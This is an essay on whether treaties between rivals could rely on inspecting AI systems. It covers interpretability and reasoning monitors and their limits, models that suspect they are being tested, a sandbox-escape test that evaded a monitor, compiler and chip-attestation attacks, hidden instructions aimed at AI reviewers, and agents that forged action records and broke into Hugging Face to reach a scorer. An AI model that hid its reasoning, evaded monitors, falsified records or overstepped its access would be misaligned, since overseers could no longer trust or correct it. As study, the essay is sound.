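The AI company Anthropic has one of the largest teams in this field. The team long aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still work on reading networks, but neither expects to be able to extract soon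 the full decision rule that the argument from inspection would ideally require.

Researchers have made more progress with a less ambitious method, translating activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about what the model was computing.

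The training does not reward descriptions for being true or for making sense to people, so the two copies could in principle settle on phrases that mean something to each other but mislead a human reader. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they measured. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without writing this down, and the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better when they could use the descriptions.

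Other tools detect more specific things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a tool that reads the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation, which can include intermediate steps of its reasoning. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built detectors for that signal.

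According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that they can never be completely reliable. A language model computes with numbers and uses words only at the beginning and end, so a description in words may always fail to represent what it is doing. Mickens recommends also isolating models in ways that do not depend on reading them, such as deciding in advance which parts of a computer system a model's output may never affect. Isolation can limit the damage an AI system does to its own operator, but it is less useful to a rival, who has to worry that the operator will remove it.

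Jordan Taylor, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a fairly hopeful personal assessment of present methods. He writes that investigators can usually find a hidden goal when developers have deliberately given it to a model and the model is aware of it. He adds that conditions may be unusually easy today compared with those that more capable models will bring.

That qualification matters for treaties because, as with the searches in Iraq, finding nothing is reassuring only if the tools would probably have found a hidden goal. Researchers can measure how often their tools succeed on models they have built, but they have much less evidence about models whose owners have prepared them for inspection.

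### Reasoning that models no longer need to write down

An inspector might learn more from a model's written reasoning, which anyone can read without special tools. A model that cannot solve a hard problem in one pass has to write out intermediate steps and build on them, so the text shows at least part of how it reached its answer. Monitors, which are often AI models, check this text and the model's actions for signs of trouble. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well such evidence lets people tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

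Written reasoning is good evidence only if the model needs to write it and has little control over what it contains. The second condition seemed to hold in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had difficulty controlling their written reasoning when told to.

By December both conditions had weakened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the institute's pre-release tests of models, and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that some of the changes came faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong competition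 student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those the best earlier model could solve this way.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models would do this without being told to.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught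 nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

The causes seem to be ordinary steps in developing better models. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction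 and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that nobody intended this. A rival's system could likewise become harder to read between inspections because its owner had improved it, so an inspector cannot treat sparse written reasoning as a sign of bad faith.

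AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. This suggests that some treaty violations would leave more evidence than others. A secret weapons programme needs months of planning, and a system that managed one would probably write a good deal about it. Deciding to launch a surprise attack might take less thought than solving a competition problem, so a system that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning might not write anything about the decision.

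### Models that suspect a test

Inspectors could test the system in realistic situations and watch what it does instead of interpreting its weights or reasoning. This deters cheating only if the system sometimes mistakes a test for a real decision, as calculated in the previous section.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in one set of AISI's tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching.

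For a treaty, the important measure is how much more often the model suspects a test when it is in one than when it is making a real decision. The 96 percent figure does not show that the model can recognise tests. If it were just as suspicious in real decisions, the suspicion would not help it behave differently in tests. But the figure does make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test might behave well for that reason. Methods for reading activations can help by revealing a suspicion that the model has not written down, as they did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

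### Could AI systems be built to be read?

Optimists reply that today's models are hard to read because developers have mostly trained them for other things. If valuable agreements required readable models, developers would have a reason to train for readability.

There is some evidence that this could work. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its final answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of earlier training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

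The method does not reward reasoning for looking harmless. Such rewards can backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's account of a small experiment that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to that account, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent during the experiment.

These results make it plausible that two governments could agree to train their systems to explain themselves, but they do not show that the explanations would remain accurate if one government later wanted to deceive the other. Reasoning that predicts a model's answers well in a million ordinary cases could still give no information about the one case the model's owner cares about.

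Another approach is to keep the decisions covered by a treaty out of the neural network. A short program that has been proved correct, like the seL4 kernel, could control whether a weapon can fire, while a neural network only gave advice. Inspectors could then understand the program that controls the weapon. But that program would need information about whether the other side had attacked or broken the agreement. If a neural network supplied it, inspectors would again have to understand a neural network, though on a smaller scale.

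AI systems might also read each other better than people can. The method for putting activations into words already relies on this to some extent, since copies of a model do the reading. A rival with the weights could make such copies and run far more investigations than human inspectors could. More intelligent systems would also make better use of whatever evidence the weights contain. But they could not detect a cryptographic backdoor unless they solved the underlying hard problem, because the proofs cover every efficient test, including any that an AI system invents.

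Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a remedy that does not require finding the backdoor. Their second construction works only if the trainer chooses the random numbers. Two rivals could generate those numbers together, using a procedure neither can bias, and the trainer could then prove it had followed the agreed method. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training. It would also require both sides to agree on the method and data beforehand, so a developer would have to reveal how it trains its best models or use a method its rival already knows.

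## Whether the inspected program is the one that runs

Inspectors who understood every weight in a rival's network would still have examined only a file. The fourth premise of the argument from inspection is that what they see is what the other party is really running, and will go on running. Suppose B agrees to let an AI system control its missiles, on condition that the system never launches first, and gives A's inspectors the system's weights and code. The inspectors then have four questions to answer:

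1. Is this a true copy of B's system?
2. Does B's machine execute what the copy says?
3. Does B have another system elsewhere that could launch the missiles?
4. Will B still be running the same system tomorrow?

If B can swap the inspected program for another without A noticing, B can deviate undetected. Duclaux and colleagues proved that mutual defection is then the only stable outcome in the disarmament game, however carefully A reads the inspected program.

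### Clean source code and a corrupted program

A genuine file can still mislead the person who reads it. Programmers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Thompson (1984) described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to corrupt the machine code without leaving a trace in the source.

Thompson began by altering a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the trick. But a compiler is also a program, and the previous version of this one had to translate each new version before it could run. So he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source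 code. He translated the altered source once, installed the resulting compiler, and deleted the alterations from the source. After that, anyone could read both programs' source code, find nothing wrong, translate everything again and still get a login program that accepted his password.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried this on another group at his employer, Bell Labs, and that the group never noticed. Thompson had also altered the tool they would have used to examine the machine code.

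B could do the same to the program that runs its network. A would read and approve the source code, but B's compiler would add an exception for a certain date. A could not detect this just by compiling the source with its own compiler and comparing the results, because even two compilers that haven't been tampered with usually produce different machine code from the same source.

Wheeler's solution takes two translations:

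1. A translates the source code of B's compiler with a compiler of its own. The machine code will differ from B's, but the new compiler should behave as the source code specifies.
2. A uses this new compiler to translate the source code of B's compiler again. If B's compiler also follows that source code, the result should match it exactly, down to the last bit.

A mismatch means that B's compiler contains something its source does not, or that there is an ordinary fault somewhere. A's compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, provided that code doesn't affect these translations. The method suits rivals because each can use a compiler that the other has never touched. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry,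 and a small corrupted compiler.

If the two match, A knows that B's compiler does what its source code says. A could still have missed a flaw in the source, and the processor might not carry out instructions correctly. Thompson warned that a well-hidden bug in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect".

Weights are harder to check this way because no compiler produced them. Their closest equivalent to source code is the training program and the training data. A could repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with B's, but B would have to hand over both the program and the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also cautions that repeating a machine-learning computation exactly may be difficult.

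### A chip that reports what it has loaded

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it has loaded. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains its commercial use. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider wants evidence that the provider's machine really ran the company's code, and it gets that evidence from the chip, which a third company made. Between A and B it would work like this:

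1. A and B agree on a version of the software, including the weights, and each calculates its hash. This is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software.
2. B's chip loads the software and calculates the hash of what it has loaded. Engineers call this step measurement.
3. A sends the chip a random number, so that B cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a private key that the manufacturer built into it.
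5. A checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for, and compares the hash with the agreed one.

A can do all this remotely. But A has to trust that B has not extracted the private key, which would let B sign anything. A also has to trust the circuits that take the measurements, and the manufacturer, which could have kept a copy of the key or vouched for a chip that reports false measurements.

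A cloud customer can usually accept this because the chipmaker has no reason to deceive it. The United States and China would have more trouble finding a chipmaker they both regard as neutral. They also can't settle the matter by studying the design. Only one component of Nvidia's system is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how it works from scattered documents and experiments, and its account of some parts is speculative.

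In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere reported that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's latest protections of this kind. SecurityWeek quotes their finding that Nvidia's attestation for AI chips also fails, because it relies on those protections. According to Schneier, the attack is cheap and fairly simple.

The makers did not dispute the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that its product does not cover this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that Nvidia did not intend an earlier generation of its chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks either.

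Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these protections are supposed to address. The makers' position may be tolerable for a cloud customer, whose provider would risk its business by tampering with the machines. In a treaty, B owns the server, can work on it for years, and has national laboratories to help. Attestation from a machine that B alone controls is therefore weak evidence of which program B is running.

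### Lessons from measuring warheads

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with information barriers, the warhead-measuring devices with a green and a red light, because each side fears that the other has tampered with them. Specialists use "certification" for the host's assurance about the device and "authentication" for the inspectors', and measures that help with one often make the other harder. For example, the inspectors would like to take the device apart after using it, but the host is unlikely to let it leave the building because it may by then contain secret information.

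Random selection helps with this problem. Suppose the host supplies ten devices that look identical. Before any of them has been near a warhead, the inspectors choose one at random to use and take four others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of using it and a 40 percent chance of taking it home. If the host has rigged two, the inspectors have a 20 percent chance of using a rigged device and a 67 percent chance of taking at least one home. This deters the host only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they dismantled it.

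The two sides can also build the device together. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists designed an information barrier made of simple parts that both sides could examine. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser later built a prototype around a type of processor from the 1970s. They reasoned that nobody making chips then could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The zero-knowledge warhead test described earlier goes further by using detectors with no electronics.

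None of this transfers easily to the chips that run large neural networks. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the only methods that might map every transistor would destroy the chip, for instance by imaging one layer, stripping it off and imaging the next. No known method can prove that two chips are identical either, so finding no problem in the destroyed chip doesn't rule out a problem in another.

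Inspectors could still sample the chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors destroy 100 of them, chosen at random. If B's plan requires altering 300 chips, the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of destroying at least one altered chip. If it requires altering only one, their chance is 1 percent. A single altered chip might let an outsider read the secret data passing through a whole group of chips.

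Building the chips jointly would avoid the need to take them apart, but it would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures many of the most advanced chips. Their home governments would probably see that as a security risk.

### Simpler devices around the chips

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that rivals could leave the AI chips unverified and instead check what goes in and out of them. The checking devices could use older and simpler chips, which the two sides could build together or examine afterwards. If they couldn't agree on one device, each might install its own on the same cable, and any difference between the two records would raise an alarm.

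A computer that both sides trust could then re-run a random sample of the recorded work with the agreed program. If 300 samples all match, A can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the recorded work came from another program. That is good evidence about a training run that lasts months, but a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a single launch order hidden among millions of harmless outputs.

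*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party. It would confirm that a rule had been followed without revealing what the chips computed, and could also enforce the rule. The design would be open source, so anyone could audit it. But auditing the design would not show that the factory followed it, which is the hardware version of Thompson's problem.

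*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if such devices account for nearly all the significant work in a data centre, no significant forbidden work can have taken place there. As with Iraq's weapons, a clean result at one site doesn't rule out forbidden work at another.

Someone also has to stop B from opening or replacing the equipment after the inspectors leave. Cameras, vibration sensors and power meters can help, especially if each has its own key, because B would then have to defeat them all at once. One cheap method is to use glitter glue, which dries in a pattern that is very hard to copy, so a photograph can later show whether a chip is the one the inspectors saw. Chips could also respond to a fresh random number from A every few seconds, which would leave B little time to tamper with them. But AI chips often break down,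 so a chip that stops responding is not proof of cheating, and an inspector would have to watch every repair.

### A jointly guarded site

The 2025 findings matter less if B is never alone with the machine. A and B could put the machine in a data centre in a third country, inspect the building and equipment together, and let nothing in or out unless both agreed. The site would also work as a commitment, because a party that withdrew would lose the computing power it had placed there.

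Scher and Thiergart warn that the parties would have to start with hardware that neither trusts, because any of the many companies that helped make it could have built in a weakness. Gaining confidence in it might take years of collaboration. Open-source processors would be easier to examine but are far slower than leading AI chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks construction could start immediately, but says some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solutions. Each side would also fear that the other might raid the building, so it might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines' memory.

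A neutral site is plausible for checking records of past work, but much less so for the system that controls B's missiles, because B would have to depend on a foreign building during a war. For armed forces, the initiative suggests that inspectors check a small data centre inside a shipping container, seal it, and let the owner take it to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it, and the owner would have to bring it back for inspection if contact failed. A would know what was in the container but not where it was, so A could not target it. However, B would again have unsupervised access to the machine, so the arrangement would depend on seals and sensors that a determined state could not defeat.

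### Building the system together

Clifton and *Freeing Thucydides* both suggested that rivals could build a new system together to carry out their agreement. A and B would not have to prove which programs they were already running. Each would watch the code, data and random numbers go into the new system, and neither would have to accept a copy from the other.

They would still need a machine they both trusted to build and run it on. If the system was a neural network, they might not understand what they had made, and one of them might have secretly poisoned the training data.

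The new system could also control only what the parties gave it. If B held back some of its missiles, even an honest treaty system could not stop B from firing them. The handover would be dangerous too, because, as Walter argued in her study of civil wars, whoever disarms first cannot defend itself if the other side cheats. Handing over control in small, equal steps would help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes this for computing power, with each state moving a little more of it to neutral territory as the other does the same.

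The table compares how far each method can answer the inspectors' questions.

| Method | Is the copy true? | Does the machine execute it? | Is there another system elsewhere? | Will it be the same tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-compiling | No answer | Rules out a corrupted compiler, but not a corrupted chip | No answer | No answer |
| Attestation | Yes, if the key and chip are sound | Yes, on the same condition | No answer | Only if A keeps asking |
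| Jointly checked devices | Yes, for the work that A re-runs | Yes, for the work that A re-runs | Only within the monitored site | Only while the devices stay in place |
| Jointly guarded site | Yes, if both watch the software go in | Only if both trust the hardware | Only within the site | Until one side leaves or seizes it |
| Jointly built system | Yes, because both made it | Only if both trust the hardware | No answer | Only if neither can alter or override it |

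### Replacements and successors

Developers regularly replace their AI systems, and a system might rewrite itself or keep learning from experience. A's inspection then becomes out of date, much as the Huguenots could infer little about a king's son from what they knew of the king.

If B replaces the system, frequent attestation could reveal the change within seconds, but that may still be too late if B can act quickly. New START's inspectors would have had months to notice extra warheads going onto submarines. Loading different software might take minutes, and a missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, so A could learn that B had abandoned the agreed system only moments before an attack.

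A would be safer if the replacement could not work without A's consent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discusses chips that run at full capacity only while they hold a valid licence, which expires unless someone renews it. If A controlled the renewals, B could not use altered software on those chips for long. But A could also cripple B's computers whenever it wanted, so B would probably demand the same power over A's. The parties could instead require several key holders to approve each renewal, though each key holder might then have a veto.

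If a system can rewrite itself, A would have to approve whatever it might turn into as well as the present version, even if its owner is honest. One possible rule is that the system may install a successor only after proving that the successor will keep the treaty.

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an AI system to approve its successor in advance. Suppose the successor acts only when it can prove, in the same proof system as the old version, that the treaty allows the action. To approve the successor, the old version would have to prove that whenever such a proof exists, the treaty does allow the action. By the theorem, it can do so only for actions it can already prove are allowed, so it cannot give a general endorsement of actions it has not yet considered. The successor could use a weaker proof system that the old version can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the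 one before.

A and B could avoid much of this by leaving unchanged the part of the system that the commitment depends on. The short launch-control program suggested earlier could stay the same for decades, on its own simple hardware, while the neural networks that advise it changed every month. This approach would suit a narrow rule about launching missiles but not a promise not to seek dominance, because no short program could decide what counts as keeping that promise.

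### Whether an AI could ever prove what it runs

People on internet forums disagree about whether this problem can be solved even in principle. Sceptics ask what could convince one AI that another is running a given piece of code, let alone that it will still be running it next week. The usual answer is that this is a fact about the physical world, which an AI could learn by observation. It might attach instruments to the other's processor, read out the memory and work out which program is there.

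Sceptics reply that the other side could tamper with the instruments or change the memory afterwards. A powerful AI would probably also be spread over many machines, so there might be no single processor to examine. Optimists sometimes answer that far more intelligent systems will find methods nobody has thought of yet. They may, but those systems could also find new ways to fake the evidence.

A more modest defence of inspection is that it can work like airport security, whose designers don't have to outwit every smuggler, only make smuggling a worse choice than travelling honestly. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, and it fits the disarmament game, where successful cheating gains 3 instead of 2 and a better than one in three chance of detection deters it. But the more a cheat stands to gain, the higher that chance must be. If B could eliminate A for good by cheating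 successfully, and valued that at 100, A would need a better than 98 percent chance of catching B in time.

One forum proposal addresses the possibility that B runs a forbidden program alongside the agreed one. Suppose B has 10,000 chips and the agreed program needs 6,000. A could constantly send B enough puzzles to keep the other 4,000 chips busy, choosing puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If B used those chips for anything else, its answers would arrive late.

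This would be extremely wasteful, and B would have no spare computing power in an emergency. B could also cheat by finding a faster way to solve the puzzles. A method twice as fast as A expected would free 2,000 chips without delaying any answers. A would also have to know how many chips B had, which it could learn only by searching for hidden data centres.

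## How inspection can be used to threaten, exploit or deceive

If engineers could guarantee that the program A inspects is the one B runs, today and next year, A would learn whether B keeps its promises. It would also learn when B backs down, which threats B gives in to and which false signals confuse it. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would notice its shortages of war material. A party that shows a rival how it makes decisions may reveal something even more useful. This casts doubt on the fifth premise of the argument from inspection, that opening up does no more harm than the mistrust it removes.

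### Racing to commit first

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party can gain by letting its rival see that it will cooperate if the rival does. The game of Chicken rewards stubbornness instead. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can either swerve or hold firm.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a game of chicken, a driver whose opponent holds firm loses 1 point by swerving and 10 by crashing. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window therefore wins, provided the other can still swerve.

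Suppose A reads B's program and finds that it yields to any opponent that has committed to holding firm. This rule ensures that B never crashes, but A now knows that committing is safe, so A commits and gets 1 while B loses 1.

B could prevent this by committing first, but A can reason the same way. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes how each party wants to commit first, so both may commit before they have thought enough. Suppose there is a chance *q* that B has already bound itself to hold firm, and that B otherwise yields. A expects −*q* from yielding and (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*, from holding firm, so holding firm is better if *q* is below one in ten. If both sides put the chance at one in twenty, both commit and each loses 10.

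Inspection prevents clashing demands only if it happens before the demands are fixed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until both demands are fixed. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed. But a rival that saw this promise could safely demand more, so each may prefer not to make it.

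Kokotajlo adds that an AI that studies its rival's commitments before making its own has in effect let the rival go first, regardless of which commits earlier in time. Each side therefore has a reason not to look at the other's commitments until it has made its own, which is a problem for mutual inspection because it depends on both sides looking.

Commitments can clash even when both sides mean to be fair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair division. Suppose they share a computer, and A could use all of it but B could use at most half. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which here gives them half each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets two thirds and B one third. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and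 B to Nash, each will treat the other's demand as bullying, and they will fight.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early could keep even intelligent systems from taking the time they need to foresee this problem and choose better commitments. He also expects AI systems to make harsher and more believable commitments than people can, because they can alter their own code. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

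Other critics propose a rule for answering demands that makes early commitment unprofitable. Suppose two parties must divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. One commits to demanding $6, and the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, the first expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. A party can safely show a rival that it follows this rule. In the computer example, B would accept A's demand for two thirds a little less than three times in four, so they would fight about a quarter of the time instead of always. The rule doesn't deter a rival that committed without considering how others would respond, and a rival might avoid considering this for fear of losing bargaining power.

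*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist its rival's influence by committing before it simulated the rival. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

A compulsory waiting period might help more. Commitments would become binding only after a delay, during which each side could see the other's commitments and withdraw its own. But each side would have to be sure that the other had made no binding commitments outside the scheme.

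### Threats against a party whose decisions are visible

Commitment also makes threats more effective. Suppose A can do 5 points of damage to B while losing 1 point itself, and threatens to do so unless B hands over something worth 4 points to each of them. A gains 4 if B gives in and loses 1 if B refuses and A carries out the threat, so the threat is worth making if the chance that B gives in is more than one in five. If A can read B's program, it no longer has to guess whether B will give in, and it can work out the largest demand B will accept, which here is just under 5.

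B could adopt a program that never gives in to threats. A would then see that it would lose 1 and gain nothing by making a threat, so letting A read the program protects B in this case. But A might still threaten B if it had committed to doing so before reading the program, or if it expected B's government to overrule the program once the damage began.

If B ignored every threat, it would also be a poor treaty partner, because it would ignore the penalties that agreements often rely on. For instance, the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose depends on a threat of punishment, but such a threat can also hold a party to a very unequal deal. B therefore needs a rule that distinguishes extortion from enforcement, and A may disagree with B about which is which.

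A surrogate goal can make threats less harmful without requiring the target to refuse them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his AI agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to get Bob to leave. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

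Alice has to believe the agent has this goal, or she will go back to threatening the business. Inspection could convince her, so the openness that exposes Bob to threats could also help him redirect them. Bob could also make the agent care slightly more about the burned money, which would give Alice a reason to prefer the harmless threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money and a pointless threat, and checked whether the models gave in to the first two equally often. Simply instructing the models worked worst. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, and a three-step method worked about as well with the fewest side effects. In this method, the model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the message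 as an ordinary threat, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in.

The models belonged to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and the researchers had to adjust the models' instructions because some never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones. The experiment suggests that developers can at least approximately give an agent a surrogate goal. It did not test whether a hostile rival would believe that the agent had this goal.

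A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies such changes for owners who send representatives to play games on their behalf.

In Chicken, A and B might arrange to lose only 2 each, instead of 10, if both hold firm. Suppose each previously held firm 10 percent of the time, the rate at which neither could gain by changing. If they keep to that rate, each one's expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.02. But the smaller penalty makes holding firm more tempting. If they adjust to it, each will hold firm half the time and expect to lose 0.5, five times as much as before the arrangement.

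The parties therefore have to bargain as if conflict were as harmful as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open how each could assure the other that it was not demanding more because conflict had become less harmful. A surrogate goal also arguably works only if a party adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Finding inputs that mislead the inspected system

A rival can also use what it learns to deceive the system it inspected. Neural networks sometimes misread slightly altered inputs, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Suppose B's treaty system watches radar for an attack, and one in a million of the disguises A could use for its missiles would fool it. A cannot test them on the real system, because a failure would raise the alarm. With a copy of the weights, A could test three million disguises at random in private and have about a 95 percent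 chance of finding one that worked. An attacker who can read the weights can usually search much more efficiently.

Defences often fail once the attacker knows how they work. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported getting past twelve published defences for language models by tailoring their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

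B could retrain its system after the inspection so that A's discoveries no longer worked, but then A would not have inspected the system B was running. Having A's inspectors work inside a guarded site and take away only a verdict would be safer. B could also show A only a short launch-control program and keep the network that interprets the radar secret, but then A would not know what B's system counted as an attack.

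### Misleading the inspector

Inspectors would probably need AI systems to read a rival's code, training data and records, and the rival could write some of that material to influence those systems. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it is examining as text, and can mistake one for the other. In 2025 journalists found research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. A state could hide similar instructions in a million pages of technical records.

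Using several AI inspectors from different developers would make deception harder. If a misleading document had a 10 percent chance of fooling each of three inspectors independently, its chance of fooling all three would be one in a thousand. But a rival with access to all three could search for a document that fooled them all, so people would still have to check some of the findings themselves.

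AI inspectors can also be unreliable when nobody has tried to influence them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gives an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had six days to examine over a thousand very long records, so it delegated much of the work to AI agents. One agent described an action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the action sound too worrying. METR had no specific evidence that either had understated the deception on purpose.

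### Records made to look honest

In the same incident, AI agents prepared false evidence for an inspector. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in, but they believed an AI scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way.

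The agents looked for ways to make the record show a legitimate success. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7 percent, METR found that an agent had falsified what a command appeared to do. All the examples it found were small tests, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to detect. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions a report of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including by inventing results and trying to hide what they had done.

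The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records. OpenAI had not set it up to do that, so the calculated flags would have passed. The agents couldn't exploit the test because they didn't know how it worked, and finding out became their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. According to an AI classification, 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour wanted access to the scorer or information about it.

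Each party to a treaty would insist on examining the inspection tools, so each could practise evading them in private. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a system, ten of which would break the treaty. The tools catch nine of the ten and pass all the honest versions. If the developer discards the nine, only one of the remaining 91 is dangerous. If it instead retrains the nine until they pass, three might become honest and six might learn to hide the fault. All 100 would then pass, including seven dangerous ones.

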